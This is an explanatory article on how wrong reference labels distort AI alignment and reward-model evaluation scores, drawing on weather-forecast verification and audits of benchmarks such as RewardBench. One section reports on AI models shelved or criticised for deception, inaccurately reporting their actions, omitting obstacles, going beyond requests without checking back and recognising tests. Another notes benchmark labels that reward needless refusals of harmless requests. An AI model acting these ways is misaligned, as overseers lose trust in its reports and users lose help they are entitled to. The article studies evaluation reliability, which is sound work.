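# Noisy ground truth in AI alignment evaluations, and how weather forecasters correct for it

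## What alignment evaluations score against

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users want it to, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or describes its own work truthfully. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that produce text and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. The evaluator gives the model a set of prompts and scores its responses against a record of what counts as good or bad. Each entry in that record is a reference label, which can be a verdict on one response, a preference between two, or a written answer that the response should match.

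Researchers often call such labels the ground truth, but the labels can be wrong. Annotators make mistakes when they hurry, automated graders misclassify responses, and two doctors can disagree about whether the same medical advice is safe. Researchers still usually report scores as if the labels were correct. If a model scores 97% on a safety test, its true pass rate may be higher or lower.

Meteorologists check their forecasts against readings from instruments such as thermometers and rain gauges. They treat these readings as having errors, whose size they can often estimate. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, lists measurement error, sampling error and representativeness error among the causes in its guide to checking forecasts. According to the guide, forecasters mostly ignore these errors, which is tolerable while they are much smaller than the error in the forecast.

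### One response in three tests

Suppose someone took their prescribed sleeping tablet an hour ago, is still awake, and asks a chatbot whether to take another. The question is borderline because it is routine for some patients, but a careless answer could do real harm to someone who has been drinking. Response A advises the person to keep to the prescribed dose, avoid mixing the tablets with alcohol, and call a pharmacist if this keeps happening. Response B just says yes.

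A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that could draw out a harmful response, and a rule for scoring the responses. The evaluator runs the model on the sleeping-tablet prompt, gets response A, and then needs a verdict of 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. Human annotators can supply it. For its GPT-5 model, OpenAI instead used other language models, called LLM judges in this role, to grade each response on a metric named "not_unsafe", meaning that the response contained nothing unsafe under the relevant OpenAI policy. Nobody can label a response before it exists, so every new model needs new verdicts, and the judge may err more often on one model's style of writing than on another's.

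In a preference comparison, an annotator sees two responses and picks the better one. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes variants in which annotators can declare a tie, mark on a scale how much better the winner is, or rank four or more responses at a time. The annotators are often crowdworkers, but an LLM judge can take their place here too, as in the chatbot test MT-Bench. The result is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which was preferred. The label is relative, so if both responses are bad and the annotator has to choose, one of them is still recorded as better.

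Developers use large numbers of preference pairs to train a reward model. They take a copy of a language model and retrain it to return a single number for any prompt and response, higher for responses that people are likely to prefer. An optimiser then adjusts the chatbot towards responses with high scores, so a fault in the reward model can spread into everything the chatbot writes. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests that dates from 1952. If response A has the score sA and response B the score sB, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

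P(A over B) = exp(sA) / (exp(sA) + exp(sB))

With scores of 2.0 and 1.0 this comes to 0.73, and with equal scores to 0.5.

A reward-model benchmark tests only the model that scores a chatbot's responses. Each item in RewardBench, built by Lambert and colleagues, has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen one gets the higher score. The result is the percentage of wins, averaged over several kinds of prompt, and guessing would score 50%. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so a chosen response that scores 1.01 against 1.00 counts the same as one that scores 2.0 against 1.0. The labels are fixed before any reward model is tested, so every reward model is scored against the same wrong labels.

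The labels in RewardBench have several origins, though Lambert and colleagues describe the pairs as human-verified whatever their source.

| Origin of the label | Pairs | What decides which response is the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| Construction rule | 984 coding pairs in six programming languages | Correct code beats code with a bug |
| Construction rule | 200 refusal pairs | A refusal beats dangerous or offensive text |
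| Ratings by an LLM judge | 105 pairs from MT-Bench | The higher rating wins: a 10 against a 1 in the easy pairs, a 7 or 8 against a 5 or 6 in the hard ones |
| Older preference datasets | About 17,200 pairs | The preference already on record in the dataset |

A construction rule takes little effort to apply, and it is reliable when it rests on an objective fact, such as that buggy code is worse than working code. It is less reliable for refusals. Preferring the refusal is right when a request is plainly dangerous, but arguably wrong for the sleeping-tablet question, where a flat refusal gives the person no help. RewardBench balances this rule with 250 pairs whose prompts contain alarming words but deserve an answer, with the helpful reply as the chosen one. How well the rule works therefore depends on how well the prompts were sorted beforehand.

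The top open reward model in the 2024 results, ArmoRM, scored 97.3% on the reasoning section, which includes the code, and 74.3% on the older datasets. Lambert and colleagues gave the older datasets half weight in the overall score, partly because of noise. It is impossible to tell from the percentages how much of the 23-point gap comes from harder judgements and how much from worse labels.

### Truth and reference label

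Truth here means the quantity the evaluator wants to know, and the reference label is an imperfect measurement of it. In OpenAI's test of GPT-5, the truth is whether a response breaks the company's policy, and the label is the LLM judge's verdict. For an evaluator who wants to know whether the response would hurt somebody, the truth is different, and the labels could still be wrong even if the judge applied the policy perfectly.

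Two misclassification rates describe the errors in yes-or-no labels. The first, r0, is the chance that a true 0 is recorded as a 1, and the second, r1, is the chance that a true 1 is recorded as a 0. In a safety test where 1 means unsafe, r0 is the rate of false alarms and r1 is the rate of misses. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 responses are truly safe and 100 are unsafe. If the judge labels 18 of the safe responses unsafe, r0 is 18/900, or 2%. If it also labels 10 of the unsafe responses safe, r1 is 10/100, or 10%, and the judge records 108 unsafe responses instead of 100. Neither rate can be calculated from the labels alone, so estimating them requires finding the true label for at least a sample of the responses by a slower, more careful method.

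Not every troublesome label is a slip of this kind, though, and the sleeping-tablet question can go wrong in quite different ways.

Suppose the person asking about the sedative also mentions drinking three glasses of wine, the response is still a plain yes, and an annotator near the end of a shift marks it safe. That label is wrong, because mixing sedatives and alcohol is dangerous. Any pharmacist would overrule the annotator, and a second, slower review would correct the label.

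In a version of the case without the wine, the response could say that some prescriptions allow a second tablet, and that the patient should take one only if the leaflet permits it and they have had nothing to drink. One doctor marks this safe because the advice is correct and the patient is likely to take something anyway. Another marks it unsafe because nobody has examined the patient and people misread leaflets at two in the morning. Both doctors are competent and read the response properly, so asking them to look again won't settle the disagreement, and recording a single 0 or 1 hides it. A closer reading of the policy might still produce one answer if the evaluator wanted to know whether the response breaks a written policy. But if the evaluator wanted to know what doctors think of the response, the correct answer includes their disagreement, and the sensible label is a proportion, such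 as the share who marked it safe.

Other tests come with a written reference answer. Suppose the answer is "Do not take another tablet, and speak to your doctor." Response A refers the person to a pharmacist, so a grader that checks for agreement with the reference marks it down. The reference is correct, but it is only one of several good replies, so the score measures similarity to that reply instead of the quality the evaluator wanted to measure. Adding other acceptable answers might help, but checking the reference more carefully would not.

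Release testing can include health questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model the company launched in September 2026, has chapters on health, resistance to manipulation, and deception. The health chapter includes HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations.

### Scoring a probability

Every answer so far has been a yes or a no, but weather forecasters often state a probability, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns a reward model's scores into one. Counting wins ignores that probability, so a confident mistake is penalized no more than a hesitant one.

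The usual remedy in meteorology is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A reward model that gives response A a probability of 0.73 scores (0.73 − 1)², or about 0.07, if the annotator chose A, and 0.73², or about 0.53, if the annotator chose B.

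The Brier score belongs to the family of proper scores. A score is proper if, on average, a forecaster does best by stating the true probability. Suppose 70% of annotators would choose response A, and a forecaster states the probability p. The expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². An honest 0.7 earns 0.21, a timid 0.5 earns 0.25 and a boastful 1.0 earns 0.30, so honesty pays. The same holds for any true probability q, because the expected score works out as

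(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the forecaster cannot change the second. The absolute difference between probability and outcome, without squaring, is not a proper score. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 1.0 gives 0.30, so the forecaster gains by feigning certainty. All proper scores are computed against the recorded outcome, so the forecast with the best expected score is the probability of the recorded label, which can differ from the probability of the truth if labels are wrong often enough.

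### A release that turned on alignment tests

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out the following month. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the request without checking back for directions. The deception included failing to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) adds that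 GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the model before it in two evaluations, which concerned authorised scope and the reporting of actions.

OpenAI had argued for that earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, with the same sort of evidence. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the September launch called GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Among other tests, it cited a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour.

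The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI reported that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argued that similar scores mean alignment has worsened, because evaluations are likely to become more misleading over time. Part of the worry is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, a problem that better labels would not fix.

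Each flag in such a simulation is a reference label, a verdict that a person or program recorded after looking at what the model did. Nothing in these accounts suggests that bad labels misled OpenAI about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company had two evaluations with results in the same direction. Still, a comparison between two models depends on the labels for both, and running more tasks reduces only sampling error, not errors in the labels. If r0 were as low as one in a thousand, 54,000 harmless tasks would still produce about 54 false flags, and severe misbehaviour may well be rare enough for 54 to matter.

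## How wrong labels change a measured score

Fifty-four false flags barely change the count if a model misbehaves thousands of times, but if it misbehaves only ten times, most of the flags are false. A short formula gives how much wrong labels distort the score on any test with yes-or-no labels.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Let p be the true share of a model's responses that are unsafe, and q the share that the judge labels unsafe. A response can get an unsafe label in two ways. Either it is unsafe and the judge notices, which has probability p(1 − r1), or it is safe and the judge raises a false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)r0. Adding the two gives

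q = p(1 − r1) + (1 − p)r0

Epidemiologists use the same formula to relate the share of people who test positive for a disease to the share who have it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in these two steps for medical data, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a judge with the rates from the earlier example, an r0 of 2% and an r1 of 10%, labels 10,000 responses from each of two models. The first model has a true unsafe rate of 1%. The judge correctly flags 90 of the 100 unsafe responses and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 safe ones, so the measured rate is 288 in 10,000, or 2.88%. The second model has a true unsafe rate of 0.5%. The judge correctly flags 45 of the 50 unsafe responses and wrongly flags 199 of the 9,950 safe ones, so the measured rate is 2.44%. The first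 model's true unsafe rate is twice the second's, but its measured rate is only 18% higher.

Rearranging the formula shows where the difference went:

q = r0 + p(1 − r0 − r1)

The first term is a floor of 2%, which even a perfectly safe model would score, and both models' scores include it. The bracket is a shrinkage factor, here 0.88, so the true gap of 0.5 percentage points becomes a measured gap of 0.44. The two models look alike because of the floor, since shrinkage alone would leave the first model's score at twice the second's.

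The two models keep their order because q rises with p as long as r0 and r1 are the same for both models and add up to less than 1. If r0 and r1 add up to exactly 1, the judge flags safe and unsafe responses at the same rate, so q does not depend on p. If they add up to more than 1, safer models get worse scores.

Label error can also make a model look better than it is. With these rates, q is higher than p when the true rate is below r0/(r0 + r1), about 17%, and lower than p when the true rate is above it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, where 1 means a correct answer, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so it overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any accuracy above that.

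Testing more responses doesn't remove the bias. With 200 responses, a 95% confidence interval around a measured 2.88% runs from roughly 0.6% to 5.2%, which includes the true 1%. With 100,000 responses, it runs from 2.78% to 2.98%, which excludes the true value. According to Lee and colleagues, existing methods for putting error bars on benchmark scores assume that the labels are correct. An evaluator who knows r0 and r1 can invert the formula to estimate p, but finding those values requires information about the judge, which collecting more responses from the model doesn't provide.

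### Why rare failures suffer most

When nearly all responses are safe, the judge has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm on a safe response and very few to miss an unsafe one. For the model with a true rate of 0.5%, false alarms add 1.99 percentage points to the measured rate and misses subtract 0.05. Halving the miss rate, r1, would move the measured rate from 2.44% to about 2.47%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate, r0, would lower it to about 1.45%.

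The same arithmetic gives the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe, p(1 − r1)/q. Medical statisticians call it the positive predictive value, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains. It falls quickly as failures become rarer, even though the judge is no less accurate:

| True unsafe rate | Measured unsafe rate | Share of flags that are correct |
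|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.6% | 92% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.88% | 31% |
| 0.5% | 2.44% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2.09% | 4% |

This is a problem for safety testing because the failures that worry developers most, such as real help with a weapon, should be rare in any model close to release. A judge accurate enough to compare two models that fail often may be useless for comparing two that rarely fail. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, only about one in every 23 flagged responses would be a real failure.

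False alarms also add random variation. To tell the 1% model from the 0.5% model with the same confidence as with perfect labels, an evaluator would need about four and a half times as many responses from each. Running more prompts is enough only if r0, the judge's false-alarm rate, is the same for both models. If r0 were 2.5% on the safer model and 2% on the other, the safer model's measured rate would be 2.94% and the other's 2.88%. This half-point difference in r0 would make the safer model look worse, and running more prompts would not correct the error.

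### Accuracy near the top

Reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench score a model by how often it agrees with fixed labels. If every item has two possible answers and 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, because it disagrees with every wrong label.

That 95% is the accuracy ceiling. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), Chen, Ye and colleagues prove that no model's expected score can exceed 1 minus the share of wrong labels, and that a perfect model reaches this limit. The proof assumes that each true answer is more likely to receive its own label than any other, and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer. The second assumption fails if, for instance, long responses are mislabelled more often. A model that favours long responses can then score above the ceiling by making the same mistakes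 as the annotators.

A model can therefore gain from being wrong. Let e be the share of wrong labels and k the share of those wrong labels that the model agrees with. Where the label is correct, the model gets the credit it deserves. Where the label is wrong, agreeing with it is a mistake that counts as a success, and disagreeing is a success that counts as a mistake. So

measured accuracy = true accuracy + e(2k − 1)

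Model C is right on 99% of items, whether or not the label is correct. In a benchmark of 10,000 items, it matches 9,405 of the 9,500 correct labels and 5 of the 500 wrong ones, so it scores 94.1%.

Model D is right on 95% of the correctly labelled items and repeats the wrong label on 90% of the mislabelled ones. It matches 9,025 correct labels and 450 wrong ones, so it scores 94.75%. Its true accuracy is 90.75%, because it is right on only 50 of the 500 mislabelled items. Model D ranks above model C even though it makes more than nine times as many mistakes.

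Model C's errors are independent of the label errors, since C is no more likely to make a mistake on a mislabelled item than on any other. Model D's errors depend on the label errors, and D would score higher than C if it repeated more than 77% of the wrong labels. It might do so if it had learned from the same annotators or picked up their preference for confident or lengthy answers. Model D is hypothetical, but researchers have measured a real program that repeats wrong labels almost as often.

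### Random flips and realistic errors

How often a model agrees with wrong labels depends on where the errors fall. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* with TRIVIA+, a dataset for testing hallucination detectors, which are programs that check whether a chatbot's answer contains claims that its source document doesn't support. It has 3,224 samples, with answers from three language models. Annotators checked the answers sentence by sentence, and some sentences went to six people before a majority vote settled the label. The task was hard enough that a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time.

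Alongside these careful labels, the researchers made four noisy sets:

- For random flips, they reversed a fraction of the final labels at random.
- For the dissenting-label set, they replaced randomly chosen final labels with the label of an annotator who had disagreed, to imitate weak quality control.
- For the dissenting-worker set, they picked an annotator at random and used all of that person's disagreeing labels, adding more annotators until enough labels were wrong. This imitates gaps in training.
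- For the weak-supervision set, they took the labels from an LLM judge.

The paper gives the noise level as 15% throughout, but the LLM judge's labels were only 74.9% accurate, so about a quarter of them must be wrong.

They then scored several detectors against each set. SelfCheckGPT, here running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, samples further answers from a language model and looks for inconsistencies. The few-shot detector uses the same prompt as the LLM judge, with three examples of misclassified answers added. The last column below is calculated from the researchers' figures with the formula for measured accuracy.

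| Labels used for scoring | SelfCheckGPT's accuracy | Few-shot detector's accuracy | Wrong labels that the few-shot detector repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human labels | 75.7% | 73.8% | |
| Random flips | 57.8% | 65.6% | 23% |
| Dissenting label | 69.2% | 68.4% | 32% |
| Dissenting worker | 71.0% | 71.6% | 43% |
| LLM judge | 74.7% | 93.0% | 88% |

The few-shot detector scores high against the judge's labels and beats SelfCheckGPT by 18 points, but it trails by about 2 points against the careful labels. If its errors had been independent of the judge's, it would have scored about 62% against the judge's labels. But it repeated 88% of the judge's mistakes, close to the 90% assumed for model D.

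Human labeling errors distorted the detectors' scores less than random label flips did. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that annotators disagree mostly about hard cases, where the detectors also make mistakes. Wrong labels then sometimes give a detector credit for its mistakes, which partly offsets the points it loses unfairly. Random flips also fall on easy cases, where a detector is usually right and the flipped label marks it wrong.

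The random flips also test the theory. With 15% of labels flipped independently of the model, measured accuracy should be 0.15 plus 0.7 times the true accuracy. The predicted figures are 67.4% for the LLM judge, 66.7% for the few-shot detector and 65.3% for a third detector with an optimised prompt. The measured figures were 66.4%, 65.6% and 64.8%, in the same order and lower by about a point at most. Accuracy fell much further than predicted for SelfCheckGPT and for a detector that the researchers had fine-tuned. Both return a score that needs a threshold, and the researchers chose the threshold to maximise F1 rather than accuracy, which may explain the larger drops.

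### The argument that noise affects every model equally

Benchmark builders sometimes argue that wrong labels distort scores but not comparisons between models, because every model faces the same errors. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) applies this argument to methods for finding mislabelled data, claiming that if mistakes in relabelling are independent of the method, they affect all methods proportionally and don't change the ranking. When two models are scored against the same fixed labels, benchmark builders hope that a shared wrong label cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

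A mislabelled item changes the gap between two models' scores only if the models answer it differently, since otherwise both gain or both lose. When they differ, the model that was right loses a point and the one that was wrong gains it, so the gap moves by two points in the wrong direction. If the wrong labels are scattered at random, this only shrinks the gap, by a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Models C and D, however, disagree on most of the mislabelled items, and C is nearly always right, so C loses ground to D even though both are scored against the same labels.

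The argument also assumes that the models share a set of labels. A safety test that grades each new response has no shared labels, because the judge reads different text from each model, and its error rates may differ between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two systems that each produce a harmful response to half of the attacks. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it measures a rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Its false alarm rate (r0) is 16% on the first system and 30% on the second, while its miss rate (r1) is 24% on the first and 10% on the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system would not reveal the problem.

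Error rates can change with the material as well as the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe in a check against human labels. The same judge called only 11.08% of responses unsafe under ordinary prompts and 18.65% under attack, which would be impossible if r0 were 37.9% throughout.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two LLM judges reversed the ranking of two models in real data. The judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but it scored 12.7 points below Qwen with one judge and 11.5 points below with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. With the first judge, the shrinkage factor 1 −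 r0 − r1 was about 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. On mathematics questions, Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate, but the judges still scored it about 4 points lower. Biology was a bad case, and Fiedler doesn't present it as typical. The mathematics result is harder to dismiss because the judges' error rates there didn't clearly differ between the models.

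Fixed labels avoid this particular problem, but their errors are rarely random. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces many to the rules used to build the items or to mistakes inherited from older datasets, and a model trained on similar material could easily learn the same patterns. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) studied image-recognition tests by removing correctly labelled pictures one at a time, so that mislabelled ones made up a growing share. Once that share was large enough, certain models ranked differently on the original labels than on the corrected ones. The paper concludes that where errors are common, someone choosing a model by its score is more likely to pick one that isn't the best.

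Even label errors that don't depend on the model can reverse a ranking by accuracy if r0 and r1 differ. Suppose two filters sort text into safe and unsafe, and are scored against fixed labels with an r0 of 2% and an r1 of 10%. A filter that correctly passes a safe text matches the label 98% of the time, and one that wrongly blocks it matches 2% of the time, so each false alarm lowers the expected score by 0.96 of an item. Each unsafe text let through lowers it by only 0.80, because the corresponding rates are 90% and 10%. Nine false alarms therefore lower a filter's expected score by 8.64 items, while ten misses lower it by 8. The filter with ten misses gets the higher expected score, although it makes more mistakes and all of them let unsafe text through. This is consistent with the proof by Chen, Ye and colleagues, which guarantees that a perfect model ranks first but not that imperfect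 models are ranked correctly.

Simulations can show how much random label errors would change a ranking. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several countries, researchers flipped labels at random 1,000 times, at rates based on the disagreements they had observed. The rankings barely changed, with an average Spearman correlation to the original of between 0.933 and 0.975 (1 means identical rankings). This is good evidence that the judge's random errors don't determine the results. The researchers add that it doesn't rule out systematic bias. Systematic bias can change scores in ways that random errors can't, as in TRIVIA+, where random flips would not have raised the few-shot detector to 93%.

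Even when every model faces exactly the same error rates, the argument shows only that label errors preserve the order of the models, while safety decisions often depend on the size of the score. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the judge labels fewer than 1% of its responses unsafe. With an r0 of 2%, even a model that never produces an unsafe response can be expected to fail. A developer who halves the true unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5% will see the measured rate drop by only 15%, and may well abandon a fix that worked.

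## Wrong labels in published alignment and reward-model tests

How much these distortions matter depends on how many labels are wrong in the tests that developers use. Researchers have looked for errors in ordinary machine-learning tests for years. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller studied image-recognition tests in 2021, and in 2025 Gema and colleagues found enough wrong labels in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, to change how the models rank.

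For *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the company Writer collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Four are preference tests used to evaluate reward models: RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three are factual multiple-choice tests, namely GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and versions of the mathematics sets MATH and GSM8K. Rechecking every label by hand was impractical, so they used the models' answers to pick out the suspicious ones.

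### Using stronger models to find wrong labels

On a correctly labeled item, strong models pick the reference answer more often than weak ones. If the reference answer is wrong, the pattern reverses, because strong models find the right answer and lose the point, while weak models sometimes match the reference by guessing.

Item response theory, a statistical method from exam research, describes this pattern with one curve per item. Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters:

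P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model of ability θ picks the reference answer. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends, and a sets how steep the curve is there. The weakest models score about c, which is near 0.5 if they are guessing between two responses. The strongest models approach d, the upper asymptote. A hard item with a correct label has a high b but a d near 1. If the label is wrong, d is low, because greater ability doesn't make a model more likely to pick a wrong reference answer.

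Fitting everything at once would involve about 80,000 parameters, so Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which the generally better models also did better. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with d set to 1, so that the curve can only rise with ability, and once with d set to 0, so that it can only fall. They flagged an item if the falling curve fit the answers better.

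Suppose a is 2, b is 0 and c is 0.5, and a weak model with ability −1 and a strong model with ability 1 answer the item. Their probabilities of picking the reference answer are 0.56 and 0.94 under the rising curve, and 0.44 and 0.06 under the falling curve. If only the weak model picks it, the probability of that outcome is 0.56 × 0.06, or about 3%, under the rising curve and 0.44 × 0.94, or about 41%, under the falling curve, so the item looks mislabelled. The real audit refits a, b and c for each curve and uses all 114 models.

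### How many labels are wrong

To measure how often the flags were right, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 classify items as correctly labelled, mislabelled or subjective, meaning that either answer was acceptable. For each item, it read arguments from up to three strong models on each side. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the top 200 items to be mislabelled, excluding subjective ones. A cruder method, which ranks items by how often the ten strongest models reject the label, reached 91.5%. Most of the signal therefore comes from strong models disagreeing with the label, and the curves add a little precision.

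Debatable items become more common further down the list. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

These figures give a rough error rate of 6.6% for the 19,164 items in the fits. About 708 of the 874 flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, as were about 549 of the 18,290 unflagged ones. Land and Bikel had left out another 1,822 items, mostly because every generative model gave the same answer, which was usually the reference answer. If all of those labels are sound, the rate for the whole collection is 6.0%. Both rates include subjective items, so the share of plainly wrong labels must be lower.

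By this estimate, deleting every flagged item from the benchmark would remove about 166 good items and still leave 549 bad ones, or 44% of the total.

The flags are very unevenly spread:

| Benchmark | Items fitted | Items flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1% |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5% |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7% |
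| Three factual tests | 6,322 | 32 | 0.5% |

Sections within a benchmark differ even more. The method flagged 112 of 349 items in the hard chat section of RM-Bench but only 4 of 1,120 in the reasoning section of RewardBench, so a two-point lead means much more in the reasoning section.

### Where the errors come from

The most common cause of wrong labels is a rule for constructing test items that selects the wrong response as the better one. Each chat item in RM-Bench pairs a correct response with one containing deliberately inserted factual errors, and each response has short, long and formatted versions. The hard section compares the short correct response with the formatted faulty one, to test whether a reward model scores style above substance. But some of the short versions are too short to be useful. For a prompt about how to make escargot, the chosen response is a one-sentence summary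 and the rejected one is a full recipe with measurements and an oven temperature, so a reward model that scores the recipe higher is marked wrong.

The rules used to label RewardBench also produce errors. Its 45 hard chat pairs from MT-Bench rely on an LLM judge's ratings, and Land and Bikel strongly flagged 8 of them. In one, the chosen response is a long list of Japanese business customs that includes the false claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. In the safety section, every flagged label they judged wrong marks the refusal of a harmless request, such as help with a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence, as the better response, so a reward model gains points on those items by preferring needless refusals.

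Other errors come from older datasets. In one GSM8K problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the solver must work out how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the reference answer is 150, and the multiple-choice version doesn't include 240. Another problem is to find how far a hawk's prey travels after the hawk drops it. The original answer was 209.1 metres, but the key became 198.7 when the problem entered MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench inherited that key, so it labels a response that answers 198.7 as better than one that answers 202.7, although both are wrong. A wrong label in RM-Bench's source material also carries over to all the style variants.

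The remaining flagged items have no single best answer, such as a pair of equally good slogans for an environmental charity.

### A reward model that agrees with the errors

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a high scorer on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, may be a real example of Model D, the hypothetical model that gained points by repeating wrong labels. On the preference tests, it agreed with 78% of the detected mislabels, compared with 38% for its peers. If 5% of the labels in a two-response test were wrong, that 40-point gap would make its measured accuracy 2 points higher than an otherwise equal model's, and its true accuracy 2 points lower.

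Land and Bikel consider two explanations. The model's developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks' sources. The developers may also have tuned the training data or the choice of model to the benchmarks themselves. They haven't released the training data, so the audit can't establish which explanation is right. The model may also have learned the same patterns as the labels in some other way. Most of the other reward models agreed with wrong labels no more often than ordinary language models did, so training on preferences doesn't seem to cause the problem by itself.

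### How far to trust the audit

GPT-5.4's verdicts are reference labels too. The method flags labels that strong models reject, and GPT-5.4 then judges whether the flags are right after reading arguments from strong models. A mistake that these models share could produce both a false flag and a false confirmation. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Leaving it out barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but that wouldn't remove mistakes it shares with the others.

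Land and Bikel's method for finding wrong labels may have flagged correct ones in GPQA Diamond. They treat the test's labels as sound because experts wrote the questions and two other experts had to answer each one correctly. The method still flagged 6 of its 165 items, or 3.6%, compared with 0.4% in the other two factual tests. On the flagged GPQA items, weak models seem to guess, while strong ones settle on the same plausible wrong option. The flags are probably least reliable on the hardest questions, and Land and Bikel describe them as a queue for review.

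The evidence that doesn't depend on GPT-5.4 is harder to dismiss. Land and Bikel read all the strongly flagged items outside GPQA themselves, more than 500 of them. They also checked 27 items on which every generative model had rejected the label, and judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other 5 debatable. Anyone can easily confirm many of the errors, such as the one about the apples.

The 3% figure for unflagged items is less reliable because it relies on GPT-5.4's judgement of labels that people mostly haven't checked. If the true figure were 2% or 4%, the overall estimate would change by about one percentage point.

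### How difficulty filters concentrate errors

Those 27 items also show that a question every model fails is unusually likely to have a wrong answer key. Benchmark builders who want a hard test often discard the questions that current models get right, which leaves a higher share of wrong answer keys in the test.

Suppose a test builder starts with 1,000 questions, 20 of which (2%) have a wrong reference answer. A model fails 98 (10%) of the 980 correctly labelled questions and 19 (95%) of the 20 mislabelled ones. If the builder keeps only the questions the model failed, 19 of the remaining 117, or about 16%, are mislabelled.

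The filter multiplies the odds that a question is mislabelled by the model's failure rate on mislabelled questions divided by its failure rate on correctly labelled ones, here 95%/10% = 9.5. Using a better model makes this worse. If the model failed only 2% of the correctly labelled questions, about 20 of them would remain alongside the 19 mislabelled ones, and nearly half of the filtered test would be mislabelled.

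Auditors can use the same effect to find errors with little effort. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, reviewed the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys in a 28-question high-school exam. The other questions it reviewed had correct keys and were hard for reasons such as depending on an image.

Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent test of 2,500 expert-level questions, was built with such a filter. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, describes how FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, compared 321 of the test's chemistry and biology answers with the scientific literature. Published evidence directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the rest depended on interpretation. Ríos blames the filter. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29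 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, so the filter was probably not the only cause.

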